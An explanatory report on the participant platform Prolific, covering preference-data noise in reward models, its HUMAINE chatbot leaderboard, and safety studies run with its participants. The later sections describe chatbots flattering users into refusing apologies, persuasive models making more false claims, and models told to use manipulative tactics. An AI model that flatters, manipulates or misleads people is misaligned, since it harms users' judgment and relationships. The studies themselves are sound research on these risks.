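In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer has a language model write two answers to each of many prompts, and people choose the better one. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model gives each answer a number *r*, called its reward, and the usual formula turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

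P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, in which only the gap between the rewards matters. People should choose A 50% of the time if the rewards are equal, 73% if A's reward is one point higher, and 88% if it is two points higher.

Finally, the language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model to produce answers that score well. No human needs to look at these answers, so a fairly small set of human choices, along with the errors in them, can shape how the model answers millions of people.

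Developers often repeat the cycle, so they want ratings quickly. OpenAI needed ratings for GPT-2, an early language model, within 30 minutes and at about 5,000 an hour, according to *OpenAI achieves 1M data points/week*, a summary of a case study by the data-labelling firm Scale AI. Scale AI checked its raters by mixing in hidden tasks whose answers it already knew.

Suppose 70% of careful people prefer answer A to answer B. Solving the formula for the reward gap gives

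r_A − r_B = ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85

If a tenth of the raters click at random, and half of those random clickers choose A, the observed share falls to 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 50% = 68%, and the fitted gap falls to ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75.

The reward model still scores A higher, but by a smaller margin. The developer would need about a quarter more comparisons to be equally sure that A is better, because A's share of the choices is now 18 points above 50% instead of 20, and the number needed is proportional to one over the square of that distance ((20/18)² is 1.23). By this estimate, the developer could pay careful raters up to about a quarter more per comparison before a pool that includes random clickers became better value. Extra comparisons don't restore the gap in scores to 0.85, though, unless the developer can estimate how many people were guessing.

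Random clicking does the most harm when nearly everyone agrees. If 95% of careful raters reject an answer, perhaps because it gives dangerous advice, the gap should be 2.94. If a tenth of raters guess, the gap shrinks by nearly a quarter, to 2.25, compared with an 11% loss in the first example. The reward model then penalizes the bad answer too little.

Raters who all make the same mistake are worse than raters who guess. Suppose 55% of careful people prefer a short answer, but a tenth of the raters always choose the longer one to avoid reading. The short answer's share falls to 0.9 × 55% = 49.5%, so the reward model learns to prefer the long answer, and collecting more data from the same people only reinforces the error. Even careful raters have shared biases. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, cite research in which people gave too little weight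 to factual errors and favoured answers that sounded confident.

Participants who ask a chatbot which answer is better would also introduce a shared error, pulling the new model towards the kind of answer the chatbot picks. Prolific's LLM check wouldn't detect this, because it covers only free-text answers.

An average can also hide disagreement. If half the raters prefer A 90% of the time and the other half have no preference, the overall share is again 70% and the gap is 0.85. But the gap is 2.20 for the first half and zero for the second, so a single reward describes neither. Prolific uses this kind of problem as a selling point, telling developers in *Training data from verified domain experts* that who makes the judgments is "an architectural decision, not an operational detail". That is fair, but choosing the raters only helps if the developer also decides what to do when they disagree.

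### Prolific's tools for AI work

In an ordinary study, every participant sees the same questionnaire, but a developer with 30,000 video clips to annotate may need only one or two people to look at each. Prolific's Taskflow tool takes a spreadsheet of web addresses and divides them among participants. In December 2025, Sinha put the limit at 30,000 tasks per study and said that Taskflow automatically reassigns tasks.

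AI Task Builder lets customers create tasks inside Prolific without separate survey software. They can have several people judge the same item and compare the answers, copy a batch to try a new version, or recruit a quota sample for a task. The tool launched in December 2024, according to Sacra's *Human Evaluation as Recurring AI Infrastructure*. Prolific also joined Google Cloud Marketplace that month, so businesses can buy its services through their existing Google accounts.

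Frontier labs mostly use the API, which can also approve finished work automatically. Asplund quotes White, the chief operating officer, as saying that a lab might need ten participants one day and a thousand the next, and that most studies fill up in under an hour.

Prolific also runs projects for customers who don't want to run their own. Its staff find and train the evaluators, write practice tasks so that everyone applies the same standards, and review the work in stages. They can keep a group together for later projects, which saves training new people each time. White criticised other managed services as slow and said they often work like "a black box". Prolific promises that its service is auditable, but customers who use it still depend more on Prolific's staff than customers who run their own studies do.

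### Annotation specialists and domain experts

Prolific calls its annotation specialists AI Taskers. It introduced them in March 2025, according to Sacra, and trains many of them itself. White put their number at over 5,000, and by December 2025 Sinha put it at more than 11,000, or about one in eighteen active participants. They have shown skill in fact-checking, comparing arguments, structured writing, or labelling images, video and audio. Customers can filter them by test scores or experience with similar work.

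The company's claims about domain experts have changed more. In April 2025, Prolific's *Train your models with verified domain expert participants, on demand* advertised over 54,000 experts in fields such as science, law and medicine, more than a quarter of the 200,000 participants the company claimed at the time. It described them as "fully verified", but this referred to their identity, and customers had to request any check of the experts' skills.

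By December, Sinha was describing a stricter process that combines skill tests, credential checks and participants' records on earlier tasks. It covered healthcare professionals, programmers, accountants, language experts and specialists in science and engineering. Sinha didn't specify which credentials each group needs or how many people had passed, so the 54,000 isn't necessarily the number who meet the newer standard. The test scores may be more useful to a developer than the credentials, since a qualified doctor can still be careless when judging chatbot answers.

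White said that Prolific could nearly always find the right people among its participants or on its waiting list. It had recruited from outside only in the months before the interview, in small numbers and for very specific skills.

### Which AI developers use Prolific

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study that recruited 610 people through Prolific to test whether the model could manipulate them. Some talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them of a position, while others read flashcards with common arguments. Researchers measured how far people's opinions moved and whether they would donate to a cause or sign a petition. The chatbot was more effective than the flashcards on most measures, but Gemini 3 Pro showed no statistically significant improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google used this result in judging that Gemini 3 Pro hadn't reached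 the company's threshold for harmful manipulation.

Ai2, a non-profit AI lab, is the best-documented user of Prolific for training data. *How Ai2 builds breakthrough AI faster with quality human data from Prolific* (Denison, 2025) quotes named staff who used Taskflow and the API to collect video captions and other annotations. They got pilot data within hours and full datasets within a week. *Molmo2* (2026), Ai2's paper on what appears to be the same project, reports that crowdworkers described video clips, marked objects on screen and wrote questions and answers about what they saw.

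Ai2 said that its video models matched leading closed systems such as Gemini and GPT. Prolific's data may well have helped, but the comparison can't separate its effect from that of Ai2's engineering. Customers are also rarely critical in case studies on a supplier's website.

Prolific names other customers with smaller projects. Shovels, which works with building permits, hired participants to label them, and a team at Carnegie Mellon University used the platform for research on image-generating models. Academics also recruited participants through Prolific for PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots.

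Most of the other evidence of Prolific's AI customers is logos. Prolific displays the Hugging Face and Inflection logos on its pages for AI developers, but a logo could represent a large contract or one researcher's questionnaire. White's statement that Prolific works with "a significant number of leading labs" is plausible, because labs often keep their data suppliers secret, but outsiders can't check it.

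### HUMAINE, Prolific's ranking of chatbots

Prolific also runs its own evaluations. For an early leaderboard, participants compared models on set tasks such as planning a trip or drafting an email. HUMAINE, which replaced it in September 2025, lets participants talk to the models about whatever they like.

Each participant chats with two unnamed models side by side. Every message goes to both, and the participant must send at least three before judging. They then choose a winner or a tie on five questions:

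- task performance and reasoning
- communication style
- how smoothly the model handles the conversation
- trust, ethics and safety
- which model is better overall.

An AI model detects low-effort messages and warns the people who send them. Prolific removed anyone who received three warnings, which was under 1.6% of participants.

According to Sinha, nearly 27,000 evaluators from 22 demographic groups had made over 100,000 comparisons of 29 models by December 2025. The groups cover three age brackets, four ethnic categories and the main political affiliations in each of the US and the UK, and many people belong to several. Sinha seems to count each answer to the five questions as a comparison, rather than each conversation. Petrova and colleagues, all Prolific employees, report 119,890 judgments from 23,404 people on 28 models, which works out at about 24,000 conversations.

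Participants earned £9 an hour and typically took 15 minutes, so their pay totalled roughly £54,000. At Prolific's corporate rate, a lab could repeat the test for about £77,000 plus VAT and the cost of running the models. That is cheap for a frontier lab, which helps explain why Prolific expects demand for such tests.

### How HUMAINE turns votes into ranks

Petrova and colleagues extend the Bradley–Terry formula to allow for ties:

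P(A wins) = e^η/Z, P(tie) = ν/Z, P(B wins) = e^−η/Z, where Z = e^η + e^−η + ν

Here η is A's advantage over B with a particular participant. It combines the difference in the two models' general skill with adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. The number ν measures how readily people declare a tie on that question. Each model gets one point for an expected win and half a point for an expected tie, and its score is its total against all the other models.

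Suppose people who choose a winner prefer model A 70% of the time, and a tie counts as half a point. If 10% of votes are ties, A wins 63% and loses 27%, for an average of 0.68 points. If 65% are ties, A wins only 24.5% and averages 0.57 points. Models therefore look much more alike on questions where people often can't decide.

The researchers estimate all of this together, so the estimates for small groups also use data from the rest of the sample. They then weight the adjustments to match the US and UK censuses. A model therefore can't rank higher just because Prolific recruited many people who like it, as long as those people differ from the public only in age, ethnicity or politics.

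The method adds its adjustments together, so it can't represent a preference that exists only among young Republicans, for example. It doesn't adjust for education or gender, and Prolific participants are probably more used to chatbots than the public is. Sending the same message to both models makes the comparison fair but somewhat less realistic, because a good follow-up to one answer may make little sense after the other.

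### What HUMAINE found

In the published study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on every question, and the researchers estimated a 95.6% probability that it was the best overall. It ranked only 13th at the time on HELM, a set of technical tests.

Age was the largest source of disagreement. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Older participants also declared ties more often (12.5%, compared with 9.7% among the youngest).

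The age difference looks real, but the other two may partly be due to chance. Many of the lower-ranked models were so close that chance could move one of them a place or two. An average shift of 1.3 places is not enough to conclude that ethnic groups want noticeably different chatbots.

Ties made up 65% of the votes on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% of the votes on which model was better overall. The researchers suggest that ordinary conversations rarely test these qualities. Someone who asks two chatbots for a pasta recipe learns almost nothing about which one is safer, so HUMAINE's trust ranking is weak evidence about safety.

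The latest dated HUMAINE ranking, from July 2026, covered 54 models. Google's models took the top three places, according to *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* (Bhatia, 2026), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was also near the top. OpenAI's three newly released GPT-5.6 models ranked 27th, 36th and 38th. They did well on technical benchmarks, but fewer than 3% of HUMAINE conversations involved technical help, and participants often found the models' answers too brief. OpenAI's older GPT-5.2 Chat, which the company had tuned for conversation, ranked 11th.

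New models have only about 1,100 comparisons each, so their exact ranks are unreliable. Even a simple win rate from that many votes has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Bhatia gives GPT-5.6 Terra, the highest-ranked of the three, a narrow edge over Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 because it should win 52% of the time, but that is too close to 50% to distinguish from an even match.

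### Ranking potential customers

Prolific wants to sell to the companies it ranks on its HUMAINE leaderboard. Google is a documented customer, and it has come first in every HUMAINE standing Prolific has reported since the study. Prolific also uses the leaderboard to advertise its services. Prolific's *The human intelligence layer for frontier AI* offers HUMAINE to model builders as a framework for their own evaluations. *HUMAINE* (Bhatia, 2026) encourages product teams to use the ranking to decide which model to build on, so a high place could be worth money to a lab.

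There is no sign that Prolific has favoured any of the companies it ranks. Participants don't know which models they are judging, and Prolific has published its data and code. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), a paper by outside researchers, uses the votes to study how groups disagree. Prolific also published an unflattering result for OpenAI, which would be a very large customer for any data supplier. But Prolific chooses which models to include, when to add them and what settings to use, and it could make these choices easier to trust by disclosing which of the ranked companies pay it.

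The ranking has a less obvious weakness, because a lab that buys preference data from Prolific trains its model to please people from the same pool that votes on HUMAINE. The lab's rank could rise without any cheating, even if the wider public liked the model no better. Prolific could limit this by keeping HUMAINE voters out of its training work. White has raised a similar concern about traditional leaderboards, telling Asplund that companies can easily game them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) supports her, citing research suggesting that success on Arena, the best-known ranking by public vote, may partly reflect adaptation to that site.

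### Meta's deal with Scale AI and the expert suppliers

Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, according to *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*, a Reuters report published by CNA. Scale AI had worked for several of Meta's rivals, which had good reason to worry about the deal. A data supplier sees what a lab asks its raters to do, which can reveal what the lab is building and where its models fail.

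White said that many customers had stepped back from Scale AI over concerns about its independence and that some of the work had come to Prolific, but she gave no figures for Prolific's share. Other suppliers gained too, including Surge AI and Handshake, a careers site that moved into AI training. None of Prolific's known investors is an AI lab, which is an advantage with these customers, though Surge and Handshake could claim much the same.

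Most of these rivals specialise in qualified experts. Mercor, which recruits professionals to train models, had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by February 2025, according to Asplund, and Handshake had $50 million from AI work by May. Sacra considers such firms strongest where a task needs a PhD or another narrow qualification, and Prolific strongest where a developer wants many kinds of ordinary people. This division is probably too simple, since Prolific also sells expert work, but it fits the history of its participant pool.

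Much of the recent growth has been in finished datasets and reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises a task and software scores the result. Snorkel AI sells both. Experts design the tasks and the scoring, and AI does much of the quality control. The company told Reuters in September 2026 that its annualised revenue had grown in a year from about $20 million to more than $350 million. Sacra estimated roughly the same revenue for Prolific in April.

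This growth threatens part of Prolific's business. If software can test whether a program runs correctly, a developer doesn't need thousands of people to vote on which program looks better. Human votes remain useful for judging qualities with no correct answer, such as tone or helpfulness, but coding is one of Snorkel's biggest areas of demand.

### Synthetic data and AI raters

AI can also replace participants directly. Developers once needed people to write example answers, but models can now often write them. Google trained Gemini 3 Pro partly on examples of step-by-step reasoning that other models generated, in preference to ones that people wrote.

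AI raters can also take over some comparisons. OpenAI built a model to rank the same answers its 1,000 participants had ranked, using only the company's published rules for how its models should behave. The model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories, where a developer would most want to hear from people. The model had already been trained on human preference data, so it wasn't a full substitute for people.

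Rubrics had more modest results. When Hitzig and colleagues scored new answers with their participants' criteria, a given person preferred the higher-scoring answer only a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking more often, in about three of four comparisons. People disagree, so no method could predict every individual's preferences. An AI rater with a good rubric may therefore be adequate for routine comparisons of average taste, but much less useful for learning how particular groups differ.

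White, who expects synthetic data to need human checkers, told Asplund that high-quality human data would remain essential for at least ten years. Snorkel's chief executive, Alex Ratner, expects all useful training data to involve both human input and automated methods. Both sell human data, so their belief in its future is unsurprising. Even if they are right that people will stay involved, developers could buy fewer hours of human work, because a few experts can now supervise a great deal of machine-written data.

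Prolific's position looks safer in evaluation. Google's manipulation research counted how often Gemini tried manipulative tactics in simulated conversations, with a chatbot playing the user. But it used real people to test whether Gemini could change minds, since a simulated user's change of opinion is weak evidence about a human's. In health, Prolific's own *Leaderboards* reports that AI judges need checking against clinicians.

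### Will personality and culture be scarce next?

Prolific's main bet is that AI labs will soon want people for their personality, temperament and cultural knowledge rather than their expertise. White told Asplund that AI companies had spent the previous 12 to 18 months looking for linguists, scientists and people with PhDs, but that models were already overtaking the experts who trained them. She thinks "the next frontier is humanity", meaning these personal qualities. For example, a developer might want resilient people to review disturbing images, or calm people for other safety work. Prolific could find them using the information it has gathered about its participants over the years.

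HUMAINE gives this argument some support. If a model can do well on technical benchmarks and still rank 38th with the public, knowing more facts isn't enough to make people enjoy using it. Preferences also differ by age and change over time, so developers need to keep collecting them.

Many people are calm or know what is polite in their own country, and most would answer questions for far less than a surgeon charges. Prolific's waiting list of a million or more suggests that ordinary human judgment is plentiful. The scarce part may be finding the right people and confirming that they are as described. Prolific could sell that service, though at a lower price than rare expertise. Personality is also hard to verify, because once participants learn that calm people get more work, many will describe themselves as calm.

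Prolific's pool is also a weak source of cultural knowledge about most of the world. White mentions people from over 40 countries who speak more than 80 languages, but the great majority of active participants live in the US, the UK and Canada. Sinha said the groups Prolific had been expanding to in 2025 included Chinese expatriates, who may know less about current life in China than people who live there. HUMAINE, Prolific's own best evidence, covers only two rich English-speaking countries and doesn't measure personality.

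Bhatia's 2026 article also fits poorly with White's prediction, since it describes the quality of expert feedback as the biggest obstacle to safer AI. The clearest sign that White is right would be labs paying more for people of a certain temperament or background than for programmers and doctors. Snorkel's growth suggests that labs were still spending heavily on programmers and doctors in 2026.

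## AI safety research done with Prolific participants

Safety researchers recruit from the same participant pool as AI developers, but mostly to study how models affect people. They have tested, for example, whether a chatbot can change people's political views and whether its flattery can lead them to refuse to apologise to a friend. The UK government funds some of this work through its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities.

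### Why researchers need so many people

A survey of chatbot users can't settle these questions. If heavy users are lonely, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have been more likely to use it. Researchers therefore use software to randomly assign each participant to a model. The groups then differ at the start only by chance, so a large difference between them at the end almost certainly comes from the model.

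The differences that researchers look for can also be small. Suppose participants rate a policy from 0 to 100, and their answers still vary by a standard deviation of 20 points after researchers allow for what each person thought beforehand. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference, the formula is:

people needed in each group = 15.7 × (20 ÷ difference)²

Detecting a difference of 10 points requires about 63 people in each group, but detecting a difference of 1 point requires about 6,300. The two best ways of instructing a chatbot to be persuasive differ by roughly one point, so comparing several instructions requires tens of thousands of people.

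Prolific has tens of thousands of active participants in Britain alone, and few university laboratories could find that many volunteers. Each participant has an ID that lets researchers invite the same person back months later without knowing their name.

### Whose preferences count

Developers often train models on human feedback without recording much about the people who gave it. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* by collecting ratings together with detailed profiles of the raters. They recruited all 1,500 participants on Prolific in November and December 2023.

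Participants first filled in a survey about their background, their values and their views on how an AI should behave. They then had up to six conversations with chatbots. Two could be about anything, two were about something that mattered to the participant, and two were about a subject that divided their community or country. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so people wouldn't anchor on their earlier scores. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, and at the end the participant explained what had been good and bad about it.

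The study collected 8,011 conversations with 21 models. The team recruited census-matched samples in the UK and the US, and ran 33 smaller studies elsewhere so that no country would dominate its region. Participants were born in 75 countries, but recruitment was weighted toward the UK and the US. Those two samples needed at least 300 people each, which leaves at most 900 for the other 33 studies, or about 27 per country. Everyone spoke English, and the researchers acknowledge that the sample still skews white, Western and educated.

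People from different backgrounds mostly talked about the same things, though older participants asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked more about abortion than people anywhere else. They often disagreed about the answers even when they asked nearly identical questions. In one cluster of messages asking whether God exists, seven participants were religious and seven were not.

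Model rankings differed between groups. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model from Meta fell seven places in Asia, and a small model from Mistral rose seven places in Africa. Kirk and colleagues found that a ranking based on 100 random people is very noisy. Their regional groups can't have been much larger than a few hundred people, so some of these shifts are probably due to chance.

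Scores also depended on the subject. Anthropic's Claude 2 did well when people could talk about anything and badly on controversial subjects, while a small open model called Zephyr did the reverse. Participants marked models down for refusing to answer and, less harshly, for phrases like "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". But features such as length, formatting and refusals explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

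In one experiment, the researchers repeatedly drew groups from their data, identified each group's favourite model, and calculated how well that model suited other people. Groups of 10 or 20 chose badly more often than groups of 100. When the groups contained only American men, the choices were worse for the population as a whole. Groups of 100 white Americans seemed to choose slightly better for the average American than mixed groups of 100, but their choices were worse for people who weren't white, which an average score would have hidden.

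No model was most people's favourite. The one that Americans picked most often had only a 45% chance of being someone's favourite among four, compared with 25% by chance. A developer that trains one model on everyone's combined preferences should therefore expect to give many users something other than their first choice.

The researchers published the data so that others could train models that adapt to individuals, find answers that people with opposing views can accept, and check AI raters against a varied group of humans. The rankings are out of date because the models are from 2023 and had to keep their answers under about 50 words. The groups probably still disagree, since Prolific's HUMAINE leaderboard has more recently shown large differences between age groups with newer models.

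### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest safety study on Prolific is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the AI Security Institute and several universities. Its 76,977 participants, all UK adults recruited through Prolific, took part in three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025.

Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement, chatted with an AI model and then rated the statement again. The researchers had told the model to argue for a particular position using one of eight randomly chosen strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or presenting facts. The experiments used 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers measured the effect of a conversation as the difference in final ratings between people the model tried to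 persuade and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

Across all the conditions, the average effect was 9.4 points on the 100-point scale. Conversation worked better than a written argument. People who chatted with GPT-4o moved 41% further than people who read a 200-word message it had written. The experiments also compared the usual explanations for why some models persuade better than others:

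| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.5 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive of several replies, on open models | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power for the model's basic training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

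Personal information made the least difference to how persuasive the AI was, although many people fear that AI will work out each voter's weak spot. The model's post-training mattered more than its size.

The software in the second row was a reward model, like the ones developers train on preference comparisons, except that it predicted how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations from their first experiment. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and the software sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This raised a small Llama model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Anyone can download that Llama model, so restricting the largest commercial models wouldn't stop a determined propagandist. The method helped commercial models much less, by about 0.6 points on average.

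More persuasive models also made more claims of fact. Hackenburg and colleagues counted 466,769 checkable claims and found that each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. They used an AI model with web search to check the claims, and its verdicts mostly agreed with those of professional fact-checkers on a subset.

About 81% of the claims were accurate, but accuracy fell when models were pushed hardest to persuade. The newer version of OpenAI's GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right when told to rely on facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The team estimated that a chatbot with the best combination of model, instructions and training would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and the views of those who had initially disagreed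 by 26.5 points. Nearly 30% of its claims would be false, compared with 16% in the average condition.

The researchers think the false claims are a by-product of producing so many claims, not the reason people change their minds. When they told a large Llama model to make up facts, it wasn't significantly more persuasive. That test is weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence is that the number of false claims didn't predict persuasion after they controlled for the total number of claims. But if a false claim works about as well as a true one, training a model only to persuade doesn't reward accuracy.

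### Chatbots against debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders. The preprint appeared in June 2026 and now includes a follow-up survey from September. Prolific supplied all 6,923 people whom the models and humans tried to persuade, and 219 of the 295 human persuaders. The debaters and professional fundraisers were recruited elsewhere.

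The experiment needed both sides of a conversation to be online at once, so the researchers opened it for four hours a day and software paired each new arrival with an AI or with a human who was free. Participants weren't told which they had. They typed in turns, for up to ten turns, and nobody could copy or paste. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinions on ten UK policies:

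| Persuader | Number | Came from Prolific | Average effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 132 | Yes | 4.7 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | Yes | 7.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 19 | No | 6.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | No | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | No | 9.7 |
| AI models | – | – | about 13 |

The tournament lasted three weeks and started with 1,154 Prolific participants. The debaters, including four world champions, chose the policies, prepared for about eight hours and competed for bonuses. For the coaching, 43 debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their improvement in persuasion could be due to chance.

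The AI models wrote an average of 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write about as much as the debaters, at the same speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The models therefore seem to win more through the amount they write than through better arguments. This result may not apply to spoken conversation, where people can't take in 300 words at once.

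In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21p more than a control group, and those who talked to a professional fundraiser gave about 7p more. The team describes the AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is uncertain because the fundraisers' true effect could be from about 1.5p to 11.6p. The AI's lead of about 15p is much more certain, with a range of 11p to 18p. Typing may also have put the fundraisers at a disadvantage, since they presumably learned their trade by speaking to people.

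Most of the effect wore off within months. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI no longer had a detectable effect on donations.

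### Flattery and apologies

People also ask chatbots for advice about their own lives, and models tend to take their side. Researchers call such excessive agreement sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured it in 11 models, without using participants. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did.

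The team then ran two experiments with Prolific participants. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum, where voters had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. Each participant read an AI reply that either took the person's side or agreed with the voters. In the second, 800 people each described a real conflict from their past and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers recruited 1,713 people for this experiment but screened out 881 who couldn't recall a suitable conflict.

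| Effect of the agreeable AI, on scales from 1 to 7 | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they had been right | 2.04 higher | 1.04 higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 1.45 lower | 0.49 lower |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

Participants also rated the agreeable replies as about 9% better, so developers who train models on people's ratings would teach the models to flatter.

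The second experiment compared a chatbot told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" with one told to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". It had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from the critical chatbot persuading people to apologise. The harm done by flattery alone could therefore be considerably smaller than the table suggests.

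In the second experiment, nobody knew who had been in the wrong either, because participants told the chatbot only their side of their own conflicts. Some may have had nothing to apologise for. The first experiment doesn't have this problem, but its participants answered questions about an apology they would never have to make. The two experiments have different weaknesses but had similar results, so agreeable chatbots probably do make people surer of themselves.

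### Government contracts and laboratory studies

The UK government bought access to participants directly through a £220,000 contract with Prolific in January 2024, according to *Human Uplift Study* (2024), a notice on Find Tender, the government's procurement website. A human uplift study measures how much better people do a task with an AI model's help than without it. Researchers can use the results to judge, for example, whether a model would make a criminal more capable. The government awarded the contract without competition, claiming that for "technical reasons", which it didn't explain in the notice, only Prolific could provide the service. The contract ran for just under seven weeks, according to Contracts Finder (2024), another government website.

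In August 2025, the AI Security Institute signed a much larger contract, agreeing to pay Prolific's American company up to £5 million for participants and platform access, according to Find a Tender (2025). This time there were two bidders. The institute planned about 20 uplift studies, each with around 200 people for about four hours, and 20 to 40 studies of AI's effects on people. Most of the effects studies would have about 1,000 participants, but a study could have as many as 25,000.

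The budget is generous for that plan. The uplift studies come to about 16,000 participant hours. Forty studies of 1,000 people would add at most 60,000 hours, based on the institute's limit of 90 minutes per study. At £12 an hour plus Prolific's corporate fee, 76,000 hours would cost about £1.3 million. The rest may be for a few very large studies, or for specialists who expect more than £12 an hour. The 2026 persuasion experiments began two months after the contract and had the institute's support, so the contract may have paid for some of their participants.

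Neither notice names the tasks in the uplift studies. Researchers can't ask strangers online to build a weapon, so they would have to use harmless tasks that need similar skills. Ordinary participants working for four hours also poorly represent trained attackers with months to prepare. Such studies can show whether an AI model helps beginners, but a result of "no uplift" would be weak evidence about experts.

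AI laboratories rarely name Prolific in their safety documents. The clearest exception is Google's report on the Gemini 3 Pro manipulation study. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's method and results more fully, covering nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. It gives the source of participants as "crowd-working platforms", so it isn't clear how many came from Prolific.

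The researchers measured how often a model used manipulative tactics separately from how often it changed someone's mind. In each study, they told one version of the model to use specific manipulative tactics and gave another a hidden goal but no such instructions. Models that used more tactics weren't consistently better at changing minds, so a developer that only counted manipulative phrases could misjudge a model's influence.

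### Paid attention and short conversations

People in these experiments are paid for their attention to a chatbot, so the measured effects are probably larger than they would be in ordinary life. The 2025 persuasion study provides some evidence against this, because participants could leave after two turns and still get the full payment, but stayed for seven on average. However, participants know that customers can reject their work, so they may not have felt free to leave.

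The main difference outside an experiment is that few people would spend 14 minutes, the typical conversation length in the 2026 study, arguing about policy with a chatbot. If a campaign persuaded 2% of voters to do it and each moved by 13 points, the average across all voters would move by 0.26 points, falling to about 0.04 points once the effect had faded to the level in the September follow-up. A campaign could do better by talking to the same voters repeatedly or just before an election, but nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

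One conversation can also give a misleading picture of how people feel about a chatbot. In a trial separate from the Prolific studies above, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a warm or a cold chatbot every weekday for four weeks (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). At first, people found the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same period, people grew sadder about ending their conversations, especially with the warm chatbots.

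If flattery works in the same way, people may like an agreeable chatbot less over time but find it harder to give up. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues couldn't detect this because each person used the AI only once. Participants' stated intention to use it again is a weak substitute for observing whether they do.

Longer studies lose more participants. About 69% of the participants in the 2026 policy experiments answered the follow-up survey months later, which is a good rate. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a site for chatting with AI characters, and cites Prolific's policies on participants' privacy. Only 439 of its 1,182 participants (37%) came back after about a year, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots by then. The people who didn't return may differ from those who did, and statistical corrections for that depend on assumptions that are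 hard to check.

### Who takes part

Both persuasion studies dealt with British politics and used only participants fluent in English. Two findings suggest that the results would differ elsewhere. PRISM found that people in different regions prefer different models, and Google DeepMind found significant differences between its British, American and Indian participants. Most chatbot users live outside the countries where Prolific has most of its participants.

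Prolific's British participants may also be getting used to these experiments. The largest of the three experiments in the 2025 study had 29,560 people, more than half the number of active UK participants in July 2026. The three together had more people than that entire pool, so either many took part more than once or the pool turned over quickly. In the 2026 policy experiments, the average participant had about four conversations. The AI already had its lead in people's first sessions, which suggests that practice doesn't explain it.

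A related problem is that participants can guess what the researchers want. Someone who rates a policy, hears an argument for it and then rates it again will probably realise that the study is about persuasion, and may change their answer to be helpful. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to explain effects that last for months. That is reasonable, but it applies only to the 1.9 points that lasted. Some of the other 11 points could come from participants trying to be helpful.

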